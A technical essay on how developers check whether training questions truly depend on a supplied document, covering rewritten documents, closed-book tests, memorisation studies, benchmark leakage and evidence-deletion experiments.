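The pair can only illustrate the effect of rewriting, because the two questions are about different standards. The question about RFC 6979 is also very easy to answer from memory. The memo is Pornin's *Deterministic Usage of the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (2013), and its author, date and category appear on every page. Anyone who cites it is likely to repeat the author and date. A question about the long tables of test values in its appendix would have been much harder to answer without the document, and would have needed more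 reading even without a rewrite.

The ages of the two standards also matter. RFC 9946 came out in April 2026, and the Qwen team announced Qwen3.8 in August 2026. Earlier drafts were public, but the teacher had probably seen far less about this protocol than about a memo that programmers had been citing for 13 years. It might have scored 17 per cent without the document even if nobody had changed a word. So the team's preference for recent documents could account for much of the contrast, whatever a low score on an altered document can prove about memory in general.

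A fairer comparison would use one old, well-known document and one set of questions. The teacher would answer each question with the original, with the rewritten version, and with neither. The questions for the two versions would differ only in the names and numbers that the rewrite changed. The 320 documents the team has already processed in both forms would be a good place to start.

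## The case for documents no model has seen

Developers run a gap check because a rewritten document may still contain facts the model has memorised. If the content never appeared in any model's training data, no model can have memorised it, and a developer can skip both the rewrite and the check.

The private pump manual is the clearest example because no current model can recall that the pump's web server listens on port 7302. The sample therefore stays context-dependent when the developer switches to a different student model. The manual is also a real, unedited document, so its numbers are consistent and the student learns nothing false from it.

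Few developers own thousands of private manuals. The alternatives are to pay people to invent documents, to look for recent or obscure ones, or to have a model write them.

### Documents that people invent

For *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) hired a data company to produce 17,954 invented documents and 89,770 question-answer pairs. The documents are about 1,000 words long and cover 17 topics, such as local news, company policies and folklore. The brief required questions that nobody could answer without the document.

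One group of workers wrote the documents. A second group wrote five questions for each from an automatic summary, and a third answered them from the full text. Because the question writers saw only the summary, about 20 per cent of the questions have no answer in the document, and the correct response is to say so. Each document took 1 to 1.5 hours, not counting research, and the workers' pay came to 620 rupees per document (about 7 US dollars at the time). At that rate, the whole set cost roughly 130,000 dollars in wages.

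To check that the content was new, Monteiro and colleagues asked models the questions without the documents. GPT-4o's responses contained on average 93.0 per cent of the words in the reference answer on TriviaQA, compared with 8.6 per cent on RepLiQA. Some of that drop may be abstention, since the prompt let models reply that a question was unanswerable. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 34.7 per cent on RepLiQA, but long responses share common words with the reference by chance, and almost none of its answers matched the reference exactly.

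A few of its high-scoring answers were right, though. One question was what the banshee is an omen of, and the answer, death, comes from real folklore. Another was what a Dr Moreno said about lack of sleep and mental health. GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested depression and anxiety, which matches what the invented doctor says. A closed-book test is therefore still worth running, as it is with RECON's invented case files.

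Paying people to invent documents doesn't guarantee that people wrote them. The company stated that its writers used no language model, but 25 documents end with notes such as "[No conclusion provided as requested.]", and 130 contain what look like unfilled blanks, such as "[Your Company]". An automatic detector was inconclusive, but the notes read very much like a chatbot's replies.

### CL-bench and its test without the context

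Dou and colleagues instead used specialists to build CL-bench, which was released in February 2026 and has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. Each context took about 20 hours of expert work, or some 10,000 hours in total. The tasks are much harder than RepLiQA's. In one kind of task, the model has to decide cases under the complete legal system of a fictional country.

Besides inventing content, the experts altered real material, such as historical events and scientific definitions. They also used niche or recent material, such as new product manuals, that training data probably covers poorly.

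Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks. GPT-5.1 solved 0.9 per cent of these, compared with 23.7 per cent of the full benchmark when it had the contexts. This is good evidence that models can't solve the tasks without the context, but much weaker evidence that they remember nothing relevant.

### What an all-or-nothing score hides

CL-bench's rule that an answer must pass every rubric can hide partial memory. With the average of 16.6 rubrics per task, a model that passed each one from memory with probability 0.7 would solve $0.7^{16.6}$ of the tasks, or about 0.3 per cent. That is lower than GPT-5.1's 0.9 per cent, so a model could apparently remember a great deal and still score no higher than GPT-5.1.

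The calculation assumes that every task has the average number of rubrics, that each rubric is equally easy, and that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing another. A task with only five rubrics would have a 17 per cent chance of success, so using the average hides the easy tasks. Rubrics for the same task also tend to pass or fail together, because a model that knows one fact from a document probably knows others.

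Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, report both kinds of score for models that *do* have the context, so we can test the assumptions. The last column gives the value the formula above predicts from each model's pass rate.

| Model, with the context | Rubrics passed | Tasks solved | Tasks solved, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 22.6% | 1.1% |
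| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69.4% | 14.1% | 0.2% |

Models that pass about 70 per cent of rubrics solve around 15 per cent of tasks, roughly 50 times as many as the formula predicts. If closed-book answers behave similarly, a score of 0.9 per cent rules out a 70 per cent pass rate.

A model that solves only 0.9 per cent of tasks may still pass a substantial share of rubrics. All three rows look roughly as they would if each task had five independent rubrics instead of 16.6. On that basis, the model would pass about 40 per cent of rubrics, since 0.4 to the power of 5 is about 1 per cent. This is a rough guess, because failures may cluster differently when the model has no document.

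Some of those passes would not come from memory. Zhong and colleagues class 55 per cent of the rubrics as tests of local requirements, such as a format, an order of steps or a compulsory check. They estimate that a model could infer 23 per cent of these from the question alone. A model could therefore pass about 13 per cent of all rubrics without the document or any memory of it.

The other local requirements can hide how much a model remembers. In one example, the document requires the exact label "Sequence_Gap_Warning" when an event number is missing. A model that remembered every fact but didn't know this label would fail the whole task.

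*CL-bench Life* (2026), a follow-up benchmark, shows how much partial success a strict score can hide. Its tasks use everyday material such as group chats, personal notes and bank statements. GPT-5.4 solved 19.3 per cent of them with the context and 1.7 per cent without, but its score with the context would be about 77 per cent if passing 60 per cent of the rubrics counted as success. Closed-book pass rates, which AllSpark's gap check already uses, would be a much better measure of what models remember. Dou and colleagues could probably calculate them from the answers they have already graded.

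### Recent and obscure documents

Dou and colleagues describe the knowledge in CL-bench as absent from pretraining. An unofficial audit of sources by the AllSpark team classed 277 of the benchmark's 500 contexts (55 per cent) as public documents, 36 as modified public documents and 184 as fictional, with 3 unclear. The team calls the audit a rough estimate. The fictional contexts have more tasks each, so public material accounts for a smaller share of the tasks (44 per cent).

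If the audit is even roughly right, the claim that all this knowledge is absent from pretraining is too strong. Dou and colleagues also make the weaker claim that their niche and recent material is largely "not well-represented" in training data, which is compatible with the audit. An obscure manual may have appeared once among trillions of training tokens and left almost no trace in the model, or it may have been published after the model's training data ended.

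Before any training on the AllSpark team's data, the team's student model solved 9.0 per cent of the tasks based on public documents and 17.5 per cent of the rest. This is slight evidence that memory wasn't helping much, since we would expect the opposite result if it were. But the public tasks may be harder, so the result doesn't show that the model had no memory of the documents.

Recent documents are attractive as training data because they are real, varied and almost free. The AllSpark team prefers documents less than six months old. But a new document can be full of old facts. An annual report repeats last year's figures, and a new standard often describes the one it replaces. *LiveBrowseComp* similarly argues that broad knowledge from pretraining can cover the facts needed to answer a benchmark question even if the benchmark never leaked. A developer who relies on recent documents should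 therefore check what is new in them, and preferably still run a closed-book test.

### Documents written by a model

A language model can write new documents quickly and cheaply, on any subject and at almost any length. The main objection is to their quality. According to *Learning to Learn from Context*, documents that models write from scratch tend to be logically simple and similar to one another, and student models trained on them improve little. This is plausible, but the paper gives no figures for it.

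CANOE, a training method from Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, is a partial reply. It starts from facts in Wikidata, a public database, such as the fact that Super Mario's country of origin is Japan. GPT-4o writes a short passage and a question around each fact, and the database supplies the answer. The 10,000 samples are of four kinds:

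| Kind of passage | Samples |
|---|---|
| States the answer plainly | 2,000 |
| Requires the model to combine several facts | 2,000 |
| Mixes in passages on other subjects | 1,000 |
| Gives a false answer in place of the true one | 5,000 |

The student then trains by reinforcement learning. For each question, it writes a full answer and a short one. It earns a reward if the short answer is exactly right, and another for following the required format. To score the full answer, the program puts it in place of the passage and checks whether the model can still get the short answer from it. Without the reward for the full answer, the student learned to copy fragments of the passage, and it summarised one article as "Comedy clubs."

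The average score across 11 tasks, including question answering, summarisation and simplification, rose from 57.4 to 73.6 for Llama-3-8B and from 60.2 to 72.4 for Qwen2.5-7B. What models learn from simple, model-written passages can evidently carry over to other texts.

But the training method seems to matter more than the passages. When Si and colleagues used the same 10,000 samples for supervised fine-tuning, the averages fell slightly, to 56.4 and 58.4. The AllSpark team's disappointing experience with model-written text is compatible with CANOE's success, because the team relies mainly on supervised fine-tuning and wants its student to reason through long technical documents.

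CANOE is also a poor example of unseen content. GPT-4o's sentences are new, but the facts behind them concern subjects from the most-visited Wikipedia pages. A model can answer many of the unaltered questions from memory, and the false answers in the other half of the data prevent it from relying on memory. Training with these altered samples raised Llama's accuracy on the short-answer tasks from 51.9 to 73.1 per cent, but replacing them with ordinary factual samples still raised it to 67.8 per cent.

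A newly written document about Super Mario can still repeat old facts, such as his country of origin. If a developer wants model-written documents with new facts, it is safer to have a program make up the facts, as RECON does.

### How novelty expires

Once a document is on the web, the next crawl may collect it and the next model may train on it. Monteiro and colleagues therefore divided RepLiQA into five parts and scheduled their release between June 2024 and June 2025. They treated the first part as possibly leaked even before its release, because they had sent it to other companies' models for testing. They say the schedule only delays the risk. By late 2026, any new model could have trained on all five parts.

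*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) shows how much of a test a model can memorise. The researchers gave four open pretrained models a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. Some wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a programming test, along with its reference solutions, and in one problem it copied the misspelling "examble". It also reproduced 85 per cent of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent of HumanEval and 0 per cent of OpenBookQA, so one model can memorise a text thoroughly while another shows little sign of it.

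These tests had been public for years, so we can't tell from the results how soon after publication a text stops being new to models. The results count only complete, word-for-word copies. On DROP, whose questions come with passages, no model reproduced more than 3.3 per cent of the items. But models can remember passages they can't recite, so the share of items no longer new to them could be much larger.

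Documents that stop being new are a bigger problem for benchmarks than for training data. A benchmark has to be new to every model tested on it, while a training document has to be new only to the student model, and the developer can keep it private. Even then, the document becomes less new each time the student trains on it, and the AllSpark team's student goes through its data three times.

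## Does a wrong answer without the document show that the model has no memory of it?

Most of the methods so far include a closed-book test. If the answer is hard to guess, a correct response shows fairly clearly that the model didn't need the document. A wrong response is harder to interpret, because the model may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it and failed to produce it this time.

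A fact that the model can't retrieve during the test may be easier to retrieve during training, because several things can help retrieval, including the document itself. If retrieval is no easier during training, a developer can reasonably treat the sample as context-dependent even if the model has stored the fact, because the model can't use a fact it can't retrieve.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

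Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate missing knowledge from failed recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the band Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They wrote ten questions about each fact and collected eight answers to every question from each of 13 models, with and without thinking.

The test for whether a model had stored a fact gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it, without thinking first. The fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's answers to either version were right. The recall test used four ordinary questions without the text. Two asked for the fact in the order the article gives it (where did Oasis first play?) and two in reverse (which band first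 played at the Boardwalk?). To pass, the model had to get more than half of its answers right on each of the four questions.

Frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent without thinking and 11 to 12 per cent with it. Thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that these models could not recall directly, but at most 20 per cent of the facts they had not stored, so it seems to help mainly with retrieval. This is another reason to let the filter model think if the student will.

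The gap is widest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least-visited fifth. It could directly recall 84.6 per cent of the stored facts in the first group and only 63.3 per cent in the second. Developers often pick obscure documents in the hope that no model has learned them, and a failed closed-book test on such a document is weaker evidence than it looks. (Even an obscure Wikipedia page is probably better covered in training data than the average pump manual, though.)

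A single question would miss fewer stored facts than the headline figures suggest, because a model had to pass all four questions to count as recalling a fact. On the questions that followed the article's order, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had stored, so an ordinary question would miss about one stored fact in six.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme form of the same problem in three small open models. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions, such as who someone's spouse is. For 9 per cent of the questions, the right answer never appeared, yet a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity ranked it above every wrong answer the model had given. The model held enough information to tell the right answer from the wrong ones, but practically never wrote it.

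Gekhman and colleagues had to supply the right answer before the classifier could rank it, so this was recognition rather than recall. A training document also supplies the right answer, so a model that can recognise 443 might pick it out of a page of numbers without working out which one the question asks for. This is speculative, but Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of options.

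### The document as a reminder

A closed-book test removes the source text, which Calderon and colleagues used to elicit stored facts. During training, the model has that text in its context again.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books. For each short passage, they calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens, and counted the continuation as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent. A continuation could therefore count as memorised even if the model would usually produce something else. Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book.

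Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of the book as a cue, and nearly 80 per cent with 800 tokens, which is still short compared with most training documents. A novel published after the model's training produced no matches at any cue length, apart from its copyright notice and some popular quotations, so the longer cue was not simply making any text easier to predict.

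The threshold of 0.1 per cent also shows why a closed-book test can miss memory that affects supervised fine-tuning. Spread over 50 tokens, it works out at an average probability of

$$0.001^{1/50}\approx 0.87$$

per token. A model at this threshold would recite the passage correctly about once in 1,000 attempts, so a handful of attempts would almost certainly miss it. But with the correct earlier tokens supplied, as in supervised fine-tuning, the student would predict each next one with a probability of about 87 per cent. On the new novel, by the same calculation, no passage averaged much above 50 per cent. This matters mainly when the teacher's answer quotes the document or follows its wording closely.

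A developer can test for this kind of memory by keeping the document and deleting only the passages that contain the answer. Calderon and colleagues tested storage in a similar way, and the test is stricter than asking the question with no document. However, it takes more compute, because the model has to process most of a long document, and the model may work out the missing answer from what remains. For example, if a company's report gives revenue for each division, the model can add up the figures to get a deleted total. The method therefore suits single facts in well-known documents better than questions that need calculation.

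Training can also change what a model recalls. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning an aligned model (one trained to behave as its developer intends) can bring back memorised text that it did not produce before. So a student that fails a closed-book test before training may pass it later, and it would make sense to repeat the test partway through training.

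Still, a model may have no memory of a document it trained on. Cooper and colleagues could not extract many passages from the books they tested, however long the cue, even though the models had trained on them. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of private information in language models, states that when researchers can recover little of something directly, this implies neither that it is gone nor that it is intact.

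### Chance and the number of attempts

A model may also answer wrongly by chance, even if it sometimes recalls the answer. If it recalls an answer 30 per cent of the time, it will fail on a single closed-book attempt 70 per cent of the time, and on all of eight independent attempts about 6 per cent of the time ($0.7^8$). In a dataset with 2,000 such questions, a filter that gives the model one attempt at each would leave about 1,400 of them, compared with about 115 if it gives the model eight.

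Rarer memories are much harder to catch:

| Chance of recall per attempt | Missed by 1 attempt | Missed by 8 attempts | Missed by 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 6% | Almost never |
| 5% | 95% | 66% | 4% |
| 1% | 99% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

This is a smaller problem for reinforcement learning than it seems. A student that recalls an answer once in 100 attempts will seldom earn a reward from memory, so keeping that question does little harm. Questions whose answers it recalls fairly often do more harm, but eight attempts catch most of these. The main exception is a fact that the model recalls more easily once it can see the document.

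The calculation also makes Calderon and colleagues' figures less alarming for developers who use a strict filter. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as recalled only if more than half of the model's answers are right, so a fact that the model recalls 30 per cent of the time counts as not recalled. A filter that gives the model eight attempts at each question and discards the question after one correct answer would usually remove a question about such a fact.

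Repeating the question helps only if the answers can vary. If the developer sets the model to always choose the most probable token, eight attempts will give more or less the same answer. Even with random sampling, repeating the question will not produce the answers that Gekhman and colleagues' models failed to give in 1,000 attempts.

Asking different questions about the same fact can help when repeating the same question doesn't. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) do this for each claim in a training answer. A helper model writes five questions about the claim, and the model to be trained answers each one twice. They treat the claim as known if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.

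Becker and colleagues want to keep what the model has memorised, so they need to be sure that a claim is memorised. A developer looking for context-dependent samples needs to be sure that it isn't, and should probably count a claim as memorised after one clearly correct answer. Some questions should also be asked in the reverse direction, because Calderon and colleagues found that direction affected recall in nearly all their models, whereas rewording a question made no significant difference on average.

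### Refusals that look like ignorance

A model that replies "I don't have access to that document" scores about the same as one that tries and fails. Whether it refuses depends partly on the prompt. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used several system prompts (standing instructions that come before the question) to make models more or less cautious on SimpleQA. All five models in that comparison gave fewer correct answers in their most cautious run than in their least cautious one, although their memory was the same in both.

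In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models true-or-false questions, then added "Unknown" as a third option. Accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5 per cent of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect.

When Ling and colleagues asked the abandoned questions again without the extra option, the models got about 66 per cent right. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so if the models guessed whenever they didn't know, they could answer only about a third of these questions, which is still a lot to misclassify. But the questions tested logical reasoning from supplied statements, not memory, and the extra option made little difference to multiple-choice questions that already had four options. The result shows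 that a refusal can be a side effect of the prompt, but it doesn't show how often refusals hide a remembered fact.

Pan and colleagues let a model refuse on a first pass, then ask the refused questions again with an instruction to answer everything. A developer who does the same can record refusals separately from wrong answers and score only the second pass. AllSpark uses only the equivalent of the second pass, with a closed-book prompt that instructs the teacher to try anyway. A model may still refuse despite such an instruction, so counting the remaining refusals is worthwhile.

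Refusals can also raise a closed-book score if the answers are graded with rubrics. The AllSpark team expects models to pass some rubrics without the document, including those that check whether an answer avoids making things up. A model that admits it can't see the document may well pass these rubrics. A closed-book pass rate of 20 per cent could therefore come from partial memory or from a refusal.

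### When rewriting changes the answer key

A model with a low closed-book score on a rewritten document may still remember the original perfectly and be giving answers that are no longer correct. In one of the AllSpark team's audits, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without the document, then scored nearly zero once the team had rewritten the standard. The team attributes the drop to memorised knowledge that "collided" with the new names, which means the model still had that knowledge.

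The team's rules require at least seven rubrics for each question, and at least five must cite specific values from the document. Suppose a question has seven rubrics, and the rewrite has changed the values cited in five of them. A model that has memorised the original perfectly will fail those five, so it can score at most 2 out of 7, or 29 per cent. The gap check's limit is 30 per cent, so the sample passes the closed-book condition even though the model remembers the original.

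*ReverseMath* (2026) reports a similar effect in mathematics. It rewrites problems to ask for a different quantity, and models sometimes still give the original answer. In one example, a model correctly works out the new answer, −1, but then rejects it because a length can't be negative, and writes "100-|-1|=20". The arithmetic is wrong, but 20 was the answer to the original problem. Models gave the original answer less often on newer tests, as we would expect if it came from memory.

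Models can also recognise the source. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) disguised famous probability puzzles while keeping their structure. Performance fell by more than 20 per cent on average, but some of the stronger models named the original puzzle.

The best evidence on the other side is that new names can block recall. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could apply scientific equations from memory. Replacing the scientific terms with invented ones, while keeping the mathematics the same, cut accuracy from 55–88 per cent to 2.5–14 per cent. If recall depends on familiar words, thorough renaming may be nearly as good as removing the memory.

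Thorough renaming is difficult, however. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to remove names from pretraining text automatically. The software missed 10 to 13 per cent of the mentions, and some people and things could still be identified from their descriptions. A long technical document contains many such descriptions.

Whether a model's memory of the original standard matters for training depends on what the question asks. If it asks for a value that the rewrite changed, the memory is harmless, because it leads to a wrong answer and the model has to take the new value from the document. A question about something the rewrite left alone, such as the purpose of the field renamed from testPort to probePort, is riskier. Without the document, nothing in the question is familiar, so even a model that knows the original standard would probably fail. In training, the same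 model sees the whole document and may recognise the standard, then answer from a memory that the closed-book test did not detect.

A developer can check for this by running the closed-book test with both the original and the new names, using a list of changes kept by the rewriting model. If the tested model can explain testPort from memory, a question about the purpose of probePort, its new name, doesn't reliably depend on the document. The question might still be worth keeping if it also asks for a changed value, but its rubrics should then give most of the weight to that value.

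### Whose memory the test measures

AllSpark's closed-book test measures the teacher's memory, and the teacher answers far more questions from memory than the untrained student does (49.6 per cent against 20.9 per cent on SimpleQA). If a developer discarded every SimpleQA question that the teacher could answer, the student's correct answers could account for at most 20.9 of the 49.6 percentage points removed. At least 28.7 points, or about 58 per cent of the discarded questions, would be ones that the student had failed and would have needed a document to answer. SimpleQA is unlike a set of questions about rulebooks and court opinions, so the real share could be very different, but the loss could be large.

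AllSpark's retry should reduce this loss, because when a sample fails, the pipeline writes a new question and new rubrics for the same document, and so often keeps the document. But the teacher must also be unable to answer the new question from memory, which may push the data towards questions harder than the student needs.

A filter that tests a stronger model may still miss text that the student remembers. With 50-token cues, Cooper and colleagues could extract 49.1 per cent of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 3.9 per cent from DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8 per cent from Qwen 2.5 72B, models of similar size. A teacher and a student from different developers may therefore remember quite different documents. AllSpark's main teacher and its student are both Qwen models, so their memories probably overlap more, though nobody has measured by how much.

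Testing the teacher is still useful because the student imitates its reasoning in supervised fine-tuning. The teacher's memory therefore matters at that stage regardless of what the student knows, whereas only the student's memory matters in reinforcement learning. The AllSpark team uses the same questions for both stages. Testing both models would let the team keep a question for reinforcement learning when the teacher knows the answer but the student doesn't.

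An answer can also draw partly on the teacher's memory. Suppose the teacher takes the port number from the pump manual and adds a remark about the manufacturer from its pretraining. The student can find the port number in the document but may have no source for the remark. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that training on such remarks does harm. They removed from a set of training answers the claims that a small Qwen model could not recall and that the prompt did not supply. After training on the edited answers, 56.2 per cent of the model's claims in short biographies were supported, compared with 36.0 per cent after ordinary training. Much of the improvement came from refusals, as the model declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4. Even so, a developer who checks whether an answer needs the document should also check whether any of it depends on the teacher's memory.

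## Does needing the document mean that the model has read and used it?

Even a perfect closed-book test would show only that the model needed something in the document. The gap check compares having the whole document with having none of it, so a question that requires 20 sections can get the same result as one that requires a single sentence.

### A sample that needs one paragraph

Suppose the pump manual is 30,000 tokens long and a question about its network settings has ten rubrics. Without the manual, the model passes three of them. Two concern the format of the answer, and one requires a safety warning that appears in most pump manuals. With the manual, the model passes five more, which cover the port and four other settings, all in one paragraph of chapter 2. It still fails the last two, which cover the appendix's exception for units with two network cards.

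| Text the model receives | Rubrics passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| The whole manual | 8 |
| The manual without that paragraph | 3 |
| That paragraph alone | 8 |

The gap check measures only the first two rows. The pass rates are 0.8 with the manual and 0.3 without it, so the sample passes the check. But the model needed only one paragraph of the manual, and it failed the rubrics that required further reading. In supervised fine-tuning, the student would learn to imitate an answer that leaves out the exception.

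The AllSpark team's rule that at least five rubrics must cite specific values doesn't prevent such samples, because all five values can come from the same place. This is quite likely in factual retrieval, one of the team's seven question types.

A model can also guess part of an answer from what it has read. If the paragraph gives 7302 as the port for the first network card, the model may guess 7303 for the second. A closed-book test can't detect this guess because the test removes the paragraph that the guess was based on.

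The sample is still useful because the student has to find one paragraph in 30,000 tokens. Adding irrelevant documents, as in the contextual robustness check of *QwenLong-L1.5*, makes the search harder. But a student that trains only on such samples gets little practice at combining passages.

*Learning What Matters* (2026) calls a block of text *necessary* if masking it changes the model's answer, and a set of blocks *sufficient* if the model gives the same answer from that set alone. The paragraph in chapter 2 is both. If the manual repeated the settings on a quick-start page, masking either copy alone would not change the answer, so each would be sufficient but neither would be necessary.

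### Removing evidence in stages

A developer can learn more by removing the evidence a bit at a time. *UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) does this with 1,717 benchmark questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. One question asks for the full progression of knee-rehabilitation exercises that the user discussed over several sessions.

A model answers each candidate question three times, first with all the relevant sessions, then with a random selection of them removed, and then with more removed, until about half are gone. Two judge models compare the second answer with the first and the third with the second. The filter keeps the question only if both judges find that the answer got worse each time.

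The second removal is useful because a question that depends on one session can lose that session only once. Suppose there are six relevant sessions and the filter removes two, then one more. If the judges make no mistakes and every loss of a needed session makes the answer worse, the chance of passing depends on how many sessions the question needs:

| Sessions needed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
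| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 6 | 100% |

The filter therefore favours questions that need many sessions, but it doesn't guarantee that every question does. Qing and colleagues acknowledge that they test only one random sequence of removals and don't prove that every session is necessary.

The judges can also be wrong. If three answers were equally good and the judges chose at random, the question would pass one time in 16. Both judges are GPT models and may well make the same mistakes, which would raise that rate to as much as one in four. Two graduate students checked 50 questions from an early version and approved at least 45.

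The benchmark also shows that models can have the evidence and still use it badly. Qing and colleagues looked at cases where a search system had retrieved at least 80 per cent of the relevant sessions. Depending on the subject, the answers averaged between 6.4 and 7.9 on a scale where 10 stands for an answer written from the relevant sessions alone. On questions about mental wellness, 53 per cent of the answers scored 6 or less, which means a clear loss for the user. Some of these answers lacked up to a fifth of the evidence, so poor use explains only part of the loss.

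In another experiment, the researchers gave the models all the relevant sessions and added irrelevant ones on similar-sounding subjects. Adding two or three irrelevant sessions cut the quality score by a quarter. The starting score came from a light paraphrase of the reference answer, though, so some of the drop may be ordinary variation between answers.

### Deleting one example from a puzzle

LastingBench's contradictory questions change what the model is asked, whereas *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) changes the evidence. It uses 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives an average of 16 phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new phrases.

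They made two altered versions of each puzzle. One leaves out a random example, and the other leaves out the example whose removal should affect the most questions. To find that example, they counted, for each example, the questions involving a word that occurs only there. By this measure, 46 of the 53 puzzles had at least one necessary example.

Three models attempted each version once. Their instructions were to use only the information in the puzzle and to answer "N/A" to any question they couldn't solve. The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers for each version, including one with no examples.

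| Model | Original | Random example deleted | Necessary example deleted | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3 | 24.1 | 29.3 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0 | 69.7 | 66.2 | 27.0 |

Removing every example lowered the models' scores by more than half, while the targeted deletion lowered them by 2 to 7 points. Only Gemini's drop was statistically significant. A small average drop is to be expected, because one deletion affects only some of a puzzle's questions.

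The models rarely abstained because of a deletion. Across the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 never abstained on a puzzle it had attempted in the original version, and Gemini did so twice. Claude did so 21 times, 11 after targeted deletions and 10 after random ones, so it doesn't seem to have been reacting to the missing evidence.

On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini did at least as well on an altered version that it had judged unsolvable as on the original, though on one of these it scored zero on both versions. Its score on the Cherokee puzzle rose from 70 to 90 per cent. Gemini may have remembered the puzzles, which are public, but Majmudar and Filatova rightly leave the cause open. Its score on another puzzle fell from 100 to 60 per cent after a deletion that it had judged harmless, so scores from a single run are quite noisy.

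Some of the "unsolvable" questions can also be solved. In the puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, the word *hoti* ("is") occurs in only one example, and Majmudar and Filatova count two of the eight questions as unanswerable without it. Gemini got seven right, so it must have answered at least one of those two correctly. One of them uses *hoti* in a sentence whose other words mean "king", "village's" and "god", so a careful solver could guess that it means "is" and then use it in the other question, without remembering any Pali.

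The study has 53 puzzles per condition and one deletion of each kind, so it can't measure small effects. It's more useful for showing how hard it is to establish that a piece of evidence is necessary, even in a one-page puzzle.

### Answers from partial cues

A model may also use a text without understanding much of it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (*Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, 2026) tested this on natural language inference, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. They deleted all the nouns and measured how much of the model's advantage over random guessing remained. If guessing gives 33 per cent accuracy and deleting the nouns lowers the model's accuracy from 83 to 58 per cent, the model has kept half of its advantage.

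The systems that answered without reasoning first kept 36 to 72 per cent of their advantage on MNLI, a widely used dataset, and 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool earlier models. Grok 4.7, the only reasoning model tested, kept similar shares on both (43 and 38 per cent).

MNLI is old and public, so models might have memorised it. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some followed MNLI's style, including its usual cues to the answer, such as "not" in a second sentence that contradicts the first. Others avoided these cues. When the researchers removed the nouns, the eight language models kept 50 to 75 per cent of their advantage on the MNLI-style items and 37 to 57 per cent on the others. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not", the models did better on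 the items without the cues.

They conclude that shortcuts in the dataset, rather than memorisation, explain why models do well on damaged MNLI items. The new items are good evidence for this because no model could have seen them. However, a single volunteer checked most of them, and the two styles also differ in length. The results were different on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with supporting passages. Without the passages, six models kept 64 to 89 per cent of their advantage on the yes-or-no questions, most likely because they had already learned the biology.

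A closed-book test would catch many of the BioASQ questions. It would also catch some of MNLI's shortcuts, because the cues are mostly in the second sentence, which serves as the question. Cues inside the document are harder to detect. A model asked whether a warranty covers flood damage might find "does not cover" near "flood" and answer no, ignoring an exception in the next clause. If the exception doesn't apply, the answer is still correct, and a closed-book test would miss the shortcut because removing the document also removes the cue.

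### Why a correct answer is a weak training signal

When reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model read every relevant passage or only one. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, tracked the share of relevant passages that a model identified during this kind of training. The share soon stopped rising, and answer accuracy levelled off with it.

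Their explanation is that a passage often helps only in combination with others. In a simplified model of training, they prove that the push towards selecting passage $j$ is at most

$$p_j(1-p_j)\,\delta_j\,\Pr(E_j)$$

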